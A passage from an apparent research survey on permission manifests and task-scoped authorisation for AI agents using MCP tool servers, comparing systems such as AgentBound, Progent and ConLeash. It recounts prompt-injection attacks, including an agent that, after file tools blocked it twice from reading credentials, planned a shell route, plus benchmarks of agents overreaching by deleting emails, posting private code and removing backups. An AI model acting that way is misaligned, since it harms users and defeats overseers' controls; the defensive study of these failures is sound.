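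A server can change an agent's catalogue by adding a tool, or by keeping a tool's name and changing what the tool does. Security researchers call the second a "rug pull" when the tool's author does it maliciously after gaining users' trust. Under MCP, a server can notify a client that its tool list has changed, and the client then fetches the new list, but the host decides whether to ask the user again. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a list of 38 threats to MCP systems, that MCP doesn't require cryptographic proof that a server's contents are unchanged. The host instead trusts a server based on its web address or its location on the user's computer.

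A host that stores "Always Allow" under a tool's name would apply the old approval to a new tool with the same name. It would be useful to repeat Michael and Roesner's tests of commercial agents, this time using a server that rewrites a tool overnight.

Hosts could protect users by storing a fingerprint of each approved definition, a short code that changes if the text does, and treating any altered tool as new. But correcting a spelling mistake would also change the fingerprint. Chrome can recognise a request for more access, but a tool's definition is free text, so software can't easily tell whether an edit expands what the tool can do or only rewords the definition. If each of thirty servers revised its tools once every three months, the user would face a new approval about every three days, mostly for trivial edits.

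A fingerprint also can't detect a change in the server's code. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly sent attackers a copy of every email. A server can do this without altering its tool's name, description or arguments. The official MCP registry might not catch it either, because a server's author has to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain to list it there, but nobody has to review the code.

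A company can avoid much of this by running a fixed version of each server and testing updates before it installs them. It can't do this with a server that someone else runs, which may change between calls.

### Tools that can do almost anything

The calculations so far count each tool once, but tools differ greatly in what they allow. A tool that renames a Slack channel does only that, while a shell can run any program on the computer and a browser can use any website where the user is logged in. One entry for a shell or a browser can allow more than the rest of the list combined, as an allow-rule for Python does.

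Blocking a tool changes what an agent can do only if no other permitted tool has the same effect. If *E*(*t*) is the set of effects that tool *t* can have, then blocking *t* matters only when

*E*(*t*) contains something that is not in *E*(*s*) for any other permitted tool *s*.

A narrow tool like `delete_file` seems to pass this test, but if the user's Dropbox folder is synchronised with their computer, a shell command can delete the same file. A user could refuse 464 tools but allow the shell, and the agent could still do most of what they refused.

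Google's coding tool Antigravity had this weakness in November 2025. It blocked its file-reading tools from opening files that a project had marked as not to be shared, which often contain passwords. The security company PromptArmor hid an instruction in tiny type on a web page, telling the agent to collect the user's cloud credentials. According to Willison's account, the file tools blocked the agent twice, and it then planned to try printing the file with a shell command. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the credentials left through the browser, whose default list of approved sites included one where anyone can record incoming requests.

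*Metis* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a study of Claude Code's permission system. An agent can produce the same effect through tools that are checked differently, so a permission system should report which routes it covers. Marking an entry "blocked" is misleading if the agent can still produce the same effect by another route.

Narrow tools can cause the same problem as general-purpose ones, because they start to overlap as a catalogue grows. An assistant barred from sending email might still be able to invite a stranger to a calendar event and put the message in the description, or share a Dropbox folder with them. Rules based on consequences would handle these cases better, provided each tool's consequences are labelled correctly.

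The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much a manifest allows. A list of 465 narrow operations may be safer than a list whose only entry is the shell. Limiting what the shell can reach makes more sense than deciding whether the agent may use it at all. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that little is lost if they are stolen.

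### Hiding tools from the model

Defenders of large catalogues can reply that an agent never looks at hundreds of tools at once. Long lists of definitions take up space that the model needs for the task and make it harder to choose the right tool. Some hosts therefore use tool search, where the model starts with a few tools, including one that searches the rest. To save Dana's contract, it might search for "upload file", receive two or three matching definitions, and call one of them.

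Withholding tool definitions from a model may well reduce accidents. A model that hasn't been shown the definition of `delete_file` is less likely to call it needlessly, although the studies of over-privileged choices didn't test this.

But hiding a tool doesn't remove the permission to use it. If an email tells the assistant to delete the shared folder, the assistant can search for a deletion tool and will find one. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) likewise distinguishes the tools an agent can reason about from those it may invoke. It argues, following Saltzer and Schroeder, that the system should check authorisation at the moment of use.

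Tool search can restrict what an assistant does if the search covers only the tools that the user has approved for the task and the host rejects calls to any others. An MCP server that leaves out tools beyond the user's scopes has a similar effect, because the service would refuse those operations anyway. If the search covers the whole catalogue, the assistant still has permission to use all 465 operations, however few it has loaded.

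Searching also gives more influence to the people who write tool descriptions. Shen, Toyoda and Leung note that the model relies on these descriptions when choosing a tool, and that they are free text the protocol doesn't validate. A malicious author could write a description that matches almost any search for sending or saving files. A user might notice an unfamiliar tool in a catalogue of seven, but probably not among several hundred, most of which they have never seen.

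## What an enforced manifest blocks and lets through

The main reply to the sceptics is that software can enforce a manifest that no user has read. The strength of this reply depends on the method of enforcement. Some developers only tell the model which tools it may use, while others make forbidden calls impossible.

### Telling a model and removing the tool

Uppala (2026) compared the two in *Prompts Don't Protect*, using 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each tagged with a domain such as payments or analytics. Uppala gave each agent a role that covered one domain, then wrote 200 requests to lure it into another. Some requests named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed special authority, and some put a harmless request first. With each request, the model received between 71 and 182 tools from both its own domain and the forbidden one.

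The table shows how often each model picked a forbidden tool. For the middle column, the prompt listed every permitted tool by name and forbade all the others. For the last column, a proxy (a program between the agent and the servers) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it.

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
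| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design. The proxy also checks each call against the agent's role, so if an injected instruction mentions a removed tool and the model calls it, the call fails.

In one case, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked Stripe's refund tool. Such claims of authority succeeded 96% of the time when the model had no guidance, and still succeeded 22% of the time when its prompt included the list.

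These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time. In a separate test, the models were free to call no tool, and 100 of the requests were impossible to satisfy with permitted tools. With the list in the prompt, Haiku called a tool for 1 of those requests, Qwen for 65 and Llama for 87. The requests differed from those in the main test, and Llama and Qwen are small, old models, so newer ones may well do better.

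Removing tools also affected ordinary work. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama succeeded slightly more often with the shorter list than with the instruction (82.1% against 77.9%), but Qwen succeeded less often (48.6% against 60.7%). The proxy never refused a permitted call, so Qwen must have made worse choices among the remaining tools.

Instructions seem to work better when nobody is trying to get around them. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of coding agents on harmless tasks. Claude Code took unrequested actions in none of its runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the testers removed that statement. Telling an agent its limits is therefore worth doing to prevent accidents, but an attacker may be able to persuade the agent to ignore them.

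Uppala's proxy grants access to tools by domain, so it would let an agent with a payments role use the refund tool to send $5,000 to an impostor.

### How AgentBound confines a server

A proxy controls which calls reach a server, but not what the server's code does next. A server on the user's own computer usually has the same access to files and the network as the user. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) examines servers that access more than their purpose implies. For example, a tool whose name and starting folder suggest it is for working on one code repository should not read files elsewhere on the disk, but neither the name nor the folder prevents it from doing so.

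AgentBound does stop it, by running each server in a container, a closed-off environment with its own view of the computer's files and network. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) based *AgentBound*'s permission vocabulary on Android's. They matched 16 uses of agents from the research literature to the Android permissions each would need. They then compared the result with macOS's permission system, removed permissions that made sense only on a phone, and added a few capabilities for desktop computers.

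Their table lists 18 capabilities, covering files, the network, devices such as the camera, and system functions such as running commands or reading environment variables (settings that often contain passwords). Their evaluation counts only 17. They don't explain the difference, but they note that some versions of the software may treat writing and deleting files as one capability.

Their main example is an agent that writes documentation for a code project, using one server for files and another for web pages:

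1. Each server comes with a manifest. The file server declares that it reads and writes files, and the web server declares that it needs outgoing network access.
2. Before the servers start, the agent has to narrow these capabilities to named folders and addresses, and the user has to consent. Here the user lets the file server read the project's folder and write its README file, and lets the web server contact one documentation site.
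3. AgentBound starts each server in a container that holds only the approved files, with a firewall that blocks every other address.
4. If the agent requests a kind of access that the manifest doesn't declare, such as environment variables, AgentBound aborts the run.

Suppose a malicious tool description contains instructions to empty every file the model reads and send the contents to an attacker. The model may follow them, but the container stops the server from changing the code files or contacting the attacker's site. On average, the container added 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation, plus a few tenths of a second when a server started.

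With AgentBound, the user still has to read and approve requests in step 2. Requests for a specific folder or web address are at least easier to judge than requests for "network access". Developers can also write a fixed address into the manifest, so that a weather server, for example, can reach only its weather service. But a folder that changes from run to run needs new consent each time. One of the testers gave the consent in the security experiments, so the results don't show what ordinary users would approve.

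AgentBound would do less for the assistant that files Dana's contract. It could confine the Dropbox server to Dropbox's address, but the server uses that address both to upload files and to delete them. Only the host or Dropbox can allow uploads and refuse deletions. Even on the user's computer, AgentBound makes a folder either read-only or open to changes, so a server that can save files there can generally delete them too.

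### Manifests written by a model

Few developers will write manifests for servers that already work without them, so Bühler and colleagues had language models draft manifests for 296 popular servers from each server's code and documentation. For each server, one model wrote five drafts and another merged them. The total cost was $99.25, including a comparison run with Android's own vocabulary.

They then wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers. Each manifest made a yes-or-no decision on 17 capabilities, and the generated manifests matched about 96.5% of the 816 decisions. But most of these decisions were easy, since hardly any server needs a camera or Bluetooth. The generated manifest was entirely right for 28 of the 48 servers (58%).

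Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the generator left out. These omissions are safer than extra permissions, because the container blocks whatever the manifest doesn't list, but they may break the server. A developer in a hurry might then fix it by declaring every capability.

Bühler and colleagues also sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers and reported an accuracy of 80.9%. That figure is based on only 21 verdicts, with 17 developers accepting the manifest and four rejecting it. Four other discussions were still open, and the remaining 71 developers never replied. With so few verdicts, the true approval rate among developers like these could plausibly range from about 58% to 95%.

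None of the developers who replied pointed out a missing capability. Bühler and colleagues count this as perfect recall, but the manifests they wrote by hand for half of the same servers revealed 23 omissions. Either most developers of those servers didn't reply, or some approved their manifests without checking closely. The objections developers did raise were about excessive permissions. One said their server should get only the environment variables it uses, and another said theirs never needed to read local files.

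### Attacks that stay within the permissions

To test AgentBound, Bühler and colleagues wrote a server to steal the private keys a user logs in with. Without AgentBound, the server read the keys and sent them out. When AgentBound blocked its network access, the server could still read the keys but not send them. When AgentBound also restricted its file access, the server couldn't read them.

AgentBound also blocked nine attacks in tests on 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers that others had published. These attacks tried to read or change files outside the approved folders, run commands, or contact unapproved addresses. Two servers, for maps and weather, secretly replaced the address of their usual service with an attacker's, and the firewall stopped both. The container blocked the resulting action whether the attack began in the server's code or in a tool description that misled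 the model.

The attacks that got through used only permitted actions, or manipulated the model without touching the computer's files or network. One server, which told the time, had a description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to the attacker whenever it used a different server's payment tool. The time server itself did nothing unusual. The payment server sent the money to the wrong recipient, but its permissions allowed transfers and it contacted its normal service. In another case, an attacker could insert commands into a server's database queries, but AgentBound could not block access to the database because the server needed it to work.

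Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope has the same weakness. Adding capabilities to the vocabulary would not fix it, because a legitimate payment and a fraudulent one can use the same tool and address. Telling them apart requires information about whom the user meant to pay.

### Damage control in Chrome extensions

Browser extensions provide evidence of how much a manifest helps when nobody reads it. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, reviewed 100 Chrome extensions, half of them the most popular and half chosen at random. In 27, they found flaws that let an attacker take over the extension's core, the part that holds its permissions. Without a permission system, the attacker would then have had all the browser's privileges. With one, the attacker got only what the extension's developer had requested:

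| What the attacker could reach | Extensions |
|---|---|
| Every website the user visits | 12 |
| Private data such as browsing history, or certain sensitive sites | 8 |
| Unimportant sites or minor nuisances | 3 |
| Nothing | 4 |

In 15 of the 27 extensions, the manifest limited which websites the attacker could reach, whether or not any user had looked at it. The developers didn't need to be security experts either, since those who wrote vulnerable extensions requested no more permissions than the others. Carlini and colleagues concluded that permissions were a worthwhile second line of defence but not good enough to be the only one. Banning two unsafe coding practices would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in the extensions' cores.

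The study covered only honest extensions that someone else might take over, not malicious ones. Prompt injection is similar, because the attacker takes over an honest agent and gets whatever permissions it has. But the manifests worked best for extensions that needed little access. A general assistant is more like the 12 extensions that could reach every website, whose manifests helped much less.

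### When most servers ask for the same thing

A manifest might also help someone spot a malicious server before installing it. Coarse capabilities are nearly useless for this because most servers use them, just as permission warnings were nearly useless when almost every Android app had one. Of the 296 servers that Bühler and colleagues studied, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables and 74.1% read files.

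Suppose that 1% of servers are malicious, that all of those request network access, and that 83.1% of servers overall do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a server requesting network access is malicious is

0.01 × 1 ÷ 0.831 ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2%.

A user who rejected every server that requested network access would turn away about 82 harmless servers for each malicious one. Among servers that requested access to environment variables, about 1.3% would be malicious. An attacker also has no reason to request rarer, more revealing permissions if common ones are enough for the attack.

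Enforcing "network access" as a single capability doesn't help much either, because a server that can contact any address can send stolen data anywhere. The firewall stopped the maps and weather servers because their permissions listed particular addresses. Listing addresses also helps a reviewer spot suspicious permissions, since nearly every server needs the network, but a maps server has no obvious reason to contact a machine unrelated to its mapping service.

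### Manifests that websites publish for agents

The manifests so far protect the user from software. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose one that protects websites from visiting agents. A site's owner publishes a file named `agent-permissions.json`, and an agent reads it before using the site. The file can contain three kinds of entry:

- Rules for parts of a page. For example, an agent may click the "Post" button at most ten times an hour, or must ask a person before following a link.
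- Guidelines in ordinary language, such as that an agent must add "_bot" to its username when it creates an account.
- Links to interfaces built for software, including MCP servers, which the owner would rather the agent used.

Marro and colleagues call the file "non-enforceable by design". It is modeled on `robots.txt`, which websites have used since 1994 to list the pages that web crawlers should leave alone. The big search engines mostly follow it, but programs that collect as much data as possible often ignore it.

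The agent's developer can enforce the rules about pages. An agent usually controls a browser through a layer of ordinary software, which can check the manifest before each click and block a forbidden one even if the model attempts it. Marro and colleagues have written a library to support this. The check binds the agent as firmly as Uppala's proxy does, but the developer chooses whether to install it and can later remove it.

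The guidelines go into the model's prompt, so they are no stronger than Uppala's list of permitted tools. A malicious site could also put a prompt injection in its guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise agents to treat the whole file as untrusted.

Developers would have some reason to comply. Many sites now block all automated visitors because they can't tell useful agents from harmful ones, and a site with a manifest could block only those that break its rules. Shops and booking services might welcome agents on these terms. Sites that depend on advertising have less to gain, since even a well-behaved agent doesn't look at ads.

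### How much overreach could a manifest stop?

Agents also exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens. Its 286 simulated tasks expand on 44 real cases of agents going beyond what their users had authorised. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions would be overreach. Every task can be completed without overreach.

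The tests covered four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks (the software that runs the model and its tools). Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

The simulation had no access controls because Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what agents do when nothing stops them, so the 19.2% is a baseline. They don't break the overreach down by tool, so nobody can calculate from their results how much of it a manifest could prevent, but individual cases show what that depends on. The table includes four of their examples and one from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of unrequested actions on harmless tasks. The last two columns show whether each type of manifest could stop the overreach without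 also blocking the task.

| What the user asked for | The overreach | Manifest listing permitted tools | Manifest naming folders and addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest emails to archive or delete | Archiving and deleting them | Yes | No |
| Diagnose a coding error and consult a forum | Posting private code on the forum | Yes | No |
| Find a figure in the agent's workspace | Reading a private finance file elsewhere | No | Yes |
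| Send show dates to a booking agent | Also sending guest lists and ticket barcodes | No | No |
| Clean up a folder | Deleting a backup of passwords with the junk | No | No |

The two types of manifest block different mistakes. A list of allowed tools can let the agent read a forum without posting to it, which a list of allowed addresses can't do because reading and posting use the same forum. Restricting the agent to a named folder keeps it away from the finance file, but a list of tools can't, because the agent has to read files for the task. Enforcing both types would have prevented three of these five mistakes. The five are only illustrations, so they don't suggest that manifests would stop 60% of overreach.

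The last two cases are harder because the agent used the right tool in the right place but acted on the wrong items. To prevent the deletion, a manifest would have to name the two junk files, and a user who knew which files those were would have needed little help deleting them.

Some of the pressures Zhang and colleagues built into the tasks would also make a manifest hard to write. In some tasks the instruction was vague about how far the agent should go, and in others it had two reasonable meanings. A person or program writing a manifest from the same instruction could misread it too. A manifest would help more where an agent takes a forbidden shortcut instead of following a slow, proper procedure, if the shortcut uses a separate tool that the manifest can leave out.

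An enforced manifest blocks a forbidden call whatever the reason for it. This gives it an advantage over defences aimed only at attackers, which would miss much of agents' overreach. In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%).

A host could also make the agent ask before doing anything outside its manifest. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the lower rate. The study's simulated user also refused every out-of-scope action the agent proposed, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved at least 40% of the overreach.

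*SNARE* (2026) found a very similar rate of overreach, 19.51%, in another study of harmless coding tasks. It attributes 56.1% of the variation between setups to the agent framework and 20.8% to the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the three frameworks had nearly the same average rates, from 18.1% to 19.7%, and the models differed more. The two studies may disagree because Zhang and colleagues removed the barriers that normally make one framework safer than another. This is only a guess, since the tasks and frameworks also differed, but it fits the survey's finding that coding agents overstep less in a framework that asks before continuing.

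Preventing even the three avoidable mistakes in the table requires a manifest that fits the current request, and no fixed manifest can fit everything users ask of a general assistant.

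## Permissions derived from the task

A host can instead work out a task-scoped permission for each request, which is narrower than the manifest, gives the agent only what that request needs, and expires when the task ends. The manifest then only sets an outer limit, so the agent can't use a tool missing from it, whatever the user asks. To file Dana's contract, the assistant would get `search_mail`, `upload_file` and `post_message` for a few minutes. If the user then asked it to tidy the inbox, it would get a different grant.

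*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions based on job roles only because nobody could issue employees new ones for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions when someone assigns the work, although working out from the text which permissions the task needs is hard. An agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however well it reasons.

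### A button that grants access

An older design avoided that step. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, wanted people to grant permissions by doing what they were going to do anyway. Taking a photo would work like this:

1. The app leaves a space on its screen, and the system puts a camera button there. The app can't alter or cover the button, which becomes active only after it has been fully visible for 200 milliseconds.
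2. The user presses the button. The system accepts only input from a real device such as a touchscreen, so the app can't press it.
3. A trusted component takes one picture and passes it to the app, which never controls the camera.

For a video, access would last until the user pressed stop. Roesner and colleagues objected to showing manifests to users but kept the manifest itself. An app could use it to declare the most access it would ever need, and the system could confine the app to that access if an attacker took it over.

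The researchers built a prototype and checked how well the idea suited 100 popular Android apps, which at the time had permanent access to everything listed in their manifests. In 91, every legitimate use of the camera, contacts and similar resources directly followed a user action. Scheduled access and a few other changes would have covered four more, leaving five that needed permanent access, for example to react to incoming texts. By their analysis, the design would also have prevented 36 of 44 known flaws in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox that exposed users' devices or data.

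The design also matched what people already believed. In a survey of 139 people, over 40% wrongly thought that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. In a second survey, of 186 people, most thought an app should not be able to use the camera before the user pressed the camera button. Users would not have had to understand a permission, because the button did what they expected.

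Roesner and colleagues also let people grant access by voice. The phrase "Take a picture" could work like the button, because the system would listen for that exact phrase and give it one meaning. A sentence typed to an agent has no such fixed meaning, and it may not specify which operations the agent needs, on which files, for whom or for how long. To prevent an app from bundling everything behind one button, the 2012 design also offered only a few fixed combinations, such as camera plus location, but an agent needs a new combination for almost every request.

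One advantage of a typed request is that the user writes it, whereas a malicious app could have disguised location buttons as the circles in a game of noughts and crosses.

### Progent: rules written for one request

Five of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed predict permissions from the context, without the user stating any rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combine such predictions with a strict check. Progent's rules cover arguments as well as tool names, so a rule can allow `send_mail` to one address and no other. It works as follows:

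1. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first set of rules. It has not yet seen any emails or web pages, so an attacker has had no chance to influence it.
2. Ordinary code checks every call and blocks any that the rules don't allow. The agent gets an error message and can try another way.
3. After a call, a model decides whether the rules might need updating. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and proposes new rules.
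4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones. Progent applies the new rules automatically if they only narrow the agent's permissions. Otherwise they need approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, Progent accepts new rules *P′* without approval only when

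*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the rules. An organisation can also add lasting rules, and a task's rules cannot allow a call that the lasting rules forbid.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their assigned tasks with Progent as without it.

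These results don't test the solver, because Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every change to the rules, imitating a careless user. The improvement therefore came from how well the model wrote the rules. The first set of rules, without any updates, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With a human reviewer, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address. Most of the people in Anthropic's and Yan's experiments were not that careful.

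The agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time even without Progent, and Progent cut this to 0.5%, so newer models have less to gain from it. Like AgentBound, Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions, such as a web page that leads an agent to book one hotel instead of another. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks of this kind from the benchmark.

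### ConLeash: approvals with limits

ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues published in May 2026, builds its permissions from the user's approvals instead of from the request. It is designed to make "Always Allow" narrower:

1. A language model summarises each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does to it.
2. ConLeash compares the summary with the user's earlier approvals and lets the call through if one of them covers it.
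3. If none does, the user sees several options of different widths, such as searching one file or everything in its folder. The chosen option becomes a rule for later calls.
4. The user can also type a ban, such as never sending files from a certain folder to outsiders. A model translates the ban into a formal rule, which no approval can override.

An approval covers a call only if the call is no wider than what the user approved in any of the four respects. If the user has let the agent search a sales folder, a second search in that folder goes ahead, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a prompt because the data comes from a wider area. Data also keeps its sensitivity level, so an archive made from a secret file counts as secret.

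Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 mostly artificial sequences of tool calls. It made the right decision for 98.2% of the 3,538 calls and caught 99.4% of those that should have led to a prompt or a block. But the researchers derived the right answers from ConLeash's own rules, so the test mainly shows how reliably the model summarises calls. ConLeash got every call right in only 82.6% of the sequences that used several servers. The model took an average of 4.7 seconds to summarise each call, while the comparison with earlier approvals took 8 milliseconds.

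They then replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 calls went beyond what the user had approved, and ConLeash caught 278 of these. In one, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder. Claude Code's auto mode caught only six, but it looks for dangerous actions rather than departures from earlier approvals. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 291 calls the developers would have minded. If each call that ConLeash caught had led to a prompt, the developers would have seen between five and six prompts per session on average.

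In the user study, 16 people tried both ConLeash and the usual choice of "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the usual prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through based on earlier approvals. It also correctly enforced 45 of the 48 bans that participants typed, but couldn't interpret "don't touch my photos", for example.

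Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and they felt they better understood what they were authorising, but nobody tested whether they did. Four of the six comparison tasks included overreach, such as emailing confidential revenue figures to an outside contractor. Li and colleagues don't report how often participants stopped the overreach with either type of prompt, which would be the best evidence of whether ConLeash protects people. A member of the research team supervised every session by video call, so participants may have been more attentive than usual.

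### Elastic least privilege: permissions with a running cost

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed giving each agent a budget for permissions. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions, such as reading public issues on GitHub. It can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner, and each borrowed permission uses up the budget for as long as the agent holds it. The budget refills gradually, but if it runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline.

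The language model that plans the agent's steps sees these costs, so it can choose a cheaper route or return a permission early. A similar idea for pricing people's access by risk dates from 2004, but its designers worried that constant decisions would burden staff. A model can compare prices at every step without that burden.

Some combinations are forbidden at any price. Parkinson and colleagues use Meta's Rule of Two, so no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or communicate outside. The closer a session comes to having all three, the more every borrowed permission costs:

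cost per minute = (total power of the borrowed permissions) ÷ (1 − *f*)

Here *f* is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. Reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The full formula adds a penalty for repeated requests.

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a failing build in a public repository. The session already includes untrusted input, so *f* is ⅓ and reading the code uses 1 ÷ ⅔ = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository adds outside communication, which raises *f* to ⅔, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) ÷ ⅓ = 12 units per minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for another six, uses 93 units, including the surcharge. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

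Nobody has built this system. The example comes from a short simulation with numbers that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. In the same simulation, an attacker tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the ban on the forbidden combination stops it from publishing anything. This fixed rule therefore provides the most important protection, and the budget only limits how much the agent can read.

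Parkinson and colleagues tested one part of the idea in their experiment with labelled tools, but the costs were fixed, and models could ignore them because they had no budget to use up. It is still unknown whether agents would save a budget or return permissions early. The costs also depend on labels that can be wrong. An independent rater agreed with 82% of the experiment's labels for whether a tool reads, writes or administers.

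### One request in all three systems

Suppose the user types "reply to Dana's latest email and attach the budget file". The assistant has to find the email, find the file and send a reply. The request doesn't specify which Dana, which of perhaps three budget files, or whether to include everyone who received the original. Nobody has run this request through all three systems, but their rules suggest roughly what each would do for a user with no earlier approvals:

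| | What it permits | When it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Searching for Dana's emails, reading files with "budget" in the name, and sending an email, which it limits to Dana's address after the search | Only if the first rules left out something the task needs |
| ConLeash | Whatever falls within the option the user picks at each prompt | Before searching the mail, reading the file and sending the reply |
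| Elastic least privilege | Reading the mail and the file for a limited time | Before sending, because the reply would complete the forbidden combination |

If the assistant then tried to delete Dana's email, Progent should block the call, because the task gives the model no reason to allow deletion. ConLeash would ask the user. Elastic least privilege would treat the deletion like the reply, as a change that completes the forbidden combination.

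Progent interrupts the user least, but an impostor could exploit this. Suppose a stranger using the name Dana sent the latest matching email. The user gave no address, so the first rules may allow a reply to anyone. After the search, the model limits replies to the stranger's address. The solver correctly identifies this as a narrower rule, so Progent applies it without asking the user, and the agent sends the budget to the stranger. The host could prevent this by taking Dana's address from the user's contacts before the agent reads any mail.

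ConLeash would give the user a chance to notice, because its prompt for sending email lets them choose which files may go to which recipients. If the user allowed files from the budget folder to go to Dana's address, ConLeash would not prompt them again before sending next month's reply. But a user who picked the widest option to avoid further prompts would lose most of this protection.

Elastic least privilege would block the reply unless the owner made an exception, even though replying with an attachment is an ordinary task for an email assistant. No budget would be large enough to allow it. Giving up access to the file wouldn't help either, because the model has already read it. The owner could avoid these refusals by not counting messages to known contacts as outside communication, but someone would have to keep the contact list accurate.

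### Working out what a task needs

Each design relies on a model or a person to interpret the user's words or the agent's calls, and models make mistakes. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models could withhold access that a task needed while granting access that it didn't. Models that hand work to other agents also tend to give them too much access, according to research cited in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026).

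Sometimes a task has no clearly correct set of permissions. *Overeager Coding Agents* notes that users rarely list what is off-limits. Zhang and colleagues compared an automated judge with a person on whether agents had overstepped, and the two agreed in 97% of a sample. Where they disagreed, the judge could treat background information as part of the authorisation when the person read the request more narrowly. The judge also had a record of everything the agent did, whereas a model that writes permissions in advance has little more than the request.

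*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the model that needs permission also writes the permissions, anyone who manipulates it can obtain more. Progent reduces this risk by writing its first rules before the agent reads anything from outside. But its developers, Shi and colleagues, assume that the user's request is harmless, which may not be true if the user pastes a suspicious email into the chat.

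Later updates carry more risk because they draw on what the agent has read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. Progent's solver now detects any such change, so the protection depends on whoever approves the change. Three types of attack aimed at the updates raised the attack success rate only marginally, even with automatic approval.

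IntentCap, a system described in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), goes further by limiting which details of a permission each source can set. A model drafts short-lived permissions from the user's request, any workflow instructions, the tool definitions and the state of the computer, and ordinary code checks the draft before the agent changes anything. Text in a document, for example, should not be able to set where data goes. This would block an instruction in an email to copy in a stranger, but the assistant still needs a source for the address when it replies to Dana.

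### Requests with no clear limits

An example from Shi and colleagues shows how hard it is to set limits in advance. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules can allow only a search for that email, because nobody has read the list yet. The list turns out to include reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so Progent has to widen the rules. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Both the real tasks and the attack arrive as email text, and only the user has the authority to decide that the agent should follow Alice's list and not the other instruction.

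Some designers want users to be more precise. PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), derives permissions from the wording of the request, down to details such as the amount of a payment. If the request refers to something indirectly or leaves out a detail, PAuth may have to ask the user about it. To test this, the researchers rewrote vague tasks from AgentDojo, for instance by replacing "necessary channels" with the particular channels. PAuth was expected to allow the calls for the rewritten tasks and block those for the vague ones. Blocking calls for vague requests is a safe default, but people use assistants partly to avoid looking up every detail first.

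*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests two other approaches. A system could show the user a readable list of proposed permissions to approve or narrow, which takes effort. It could also use ready-made sets of permissions for common kinds of task, which are less flexible. Ready-made sets would suit an assistant that files contracts every week, but they wouldn't help with Alice's list, which could contain anything.

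### The return of the prompt

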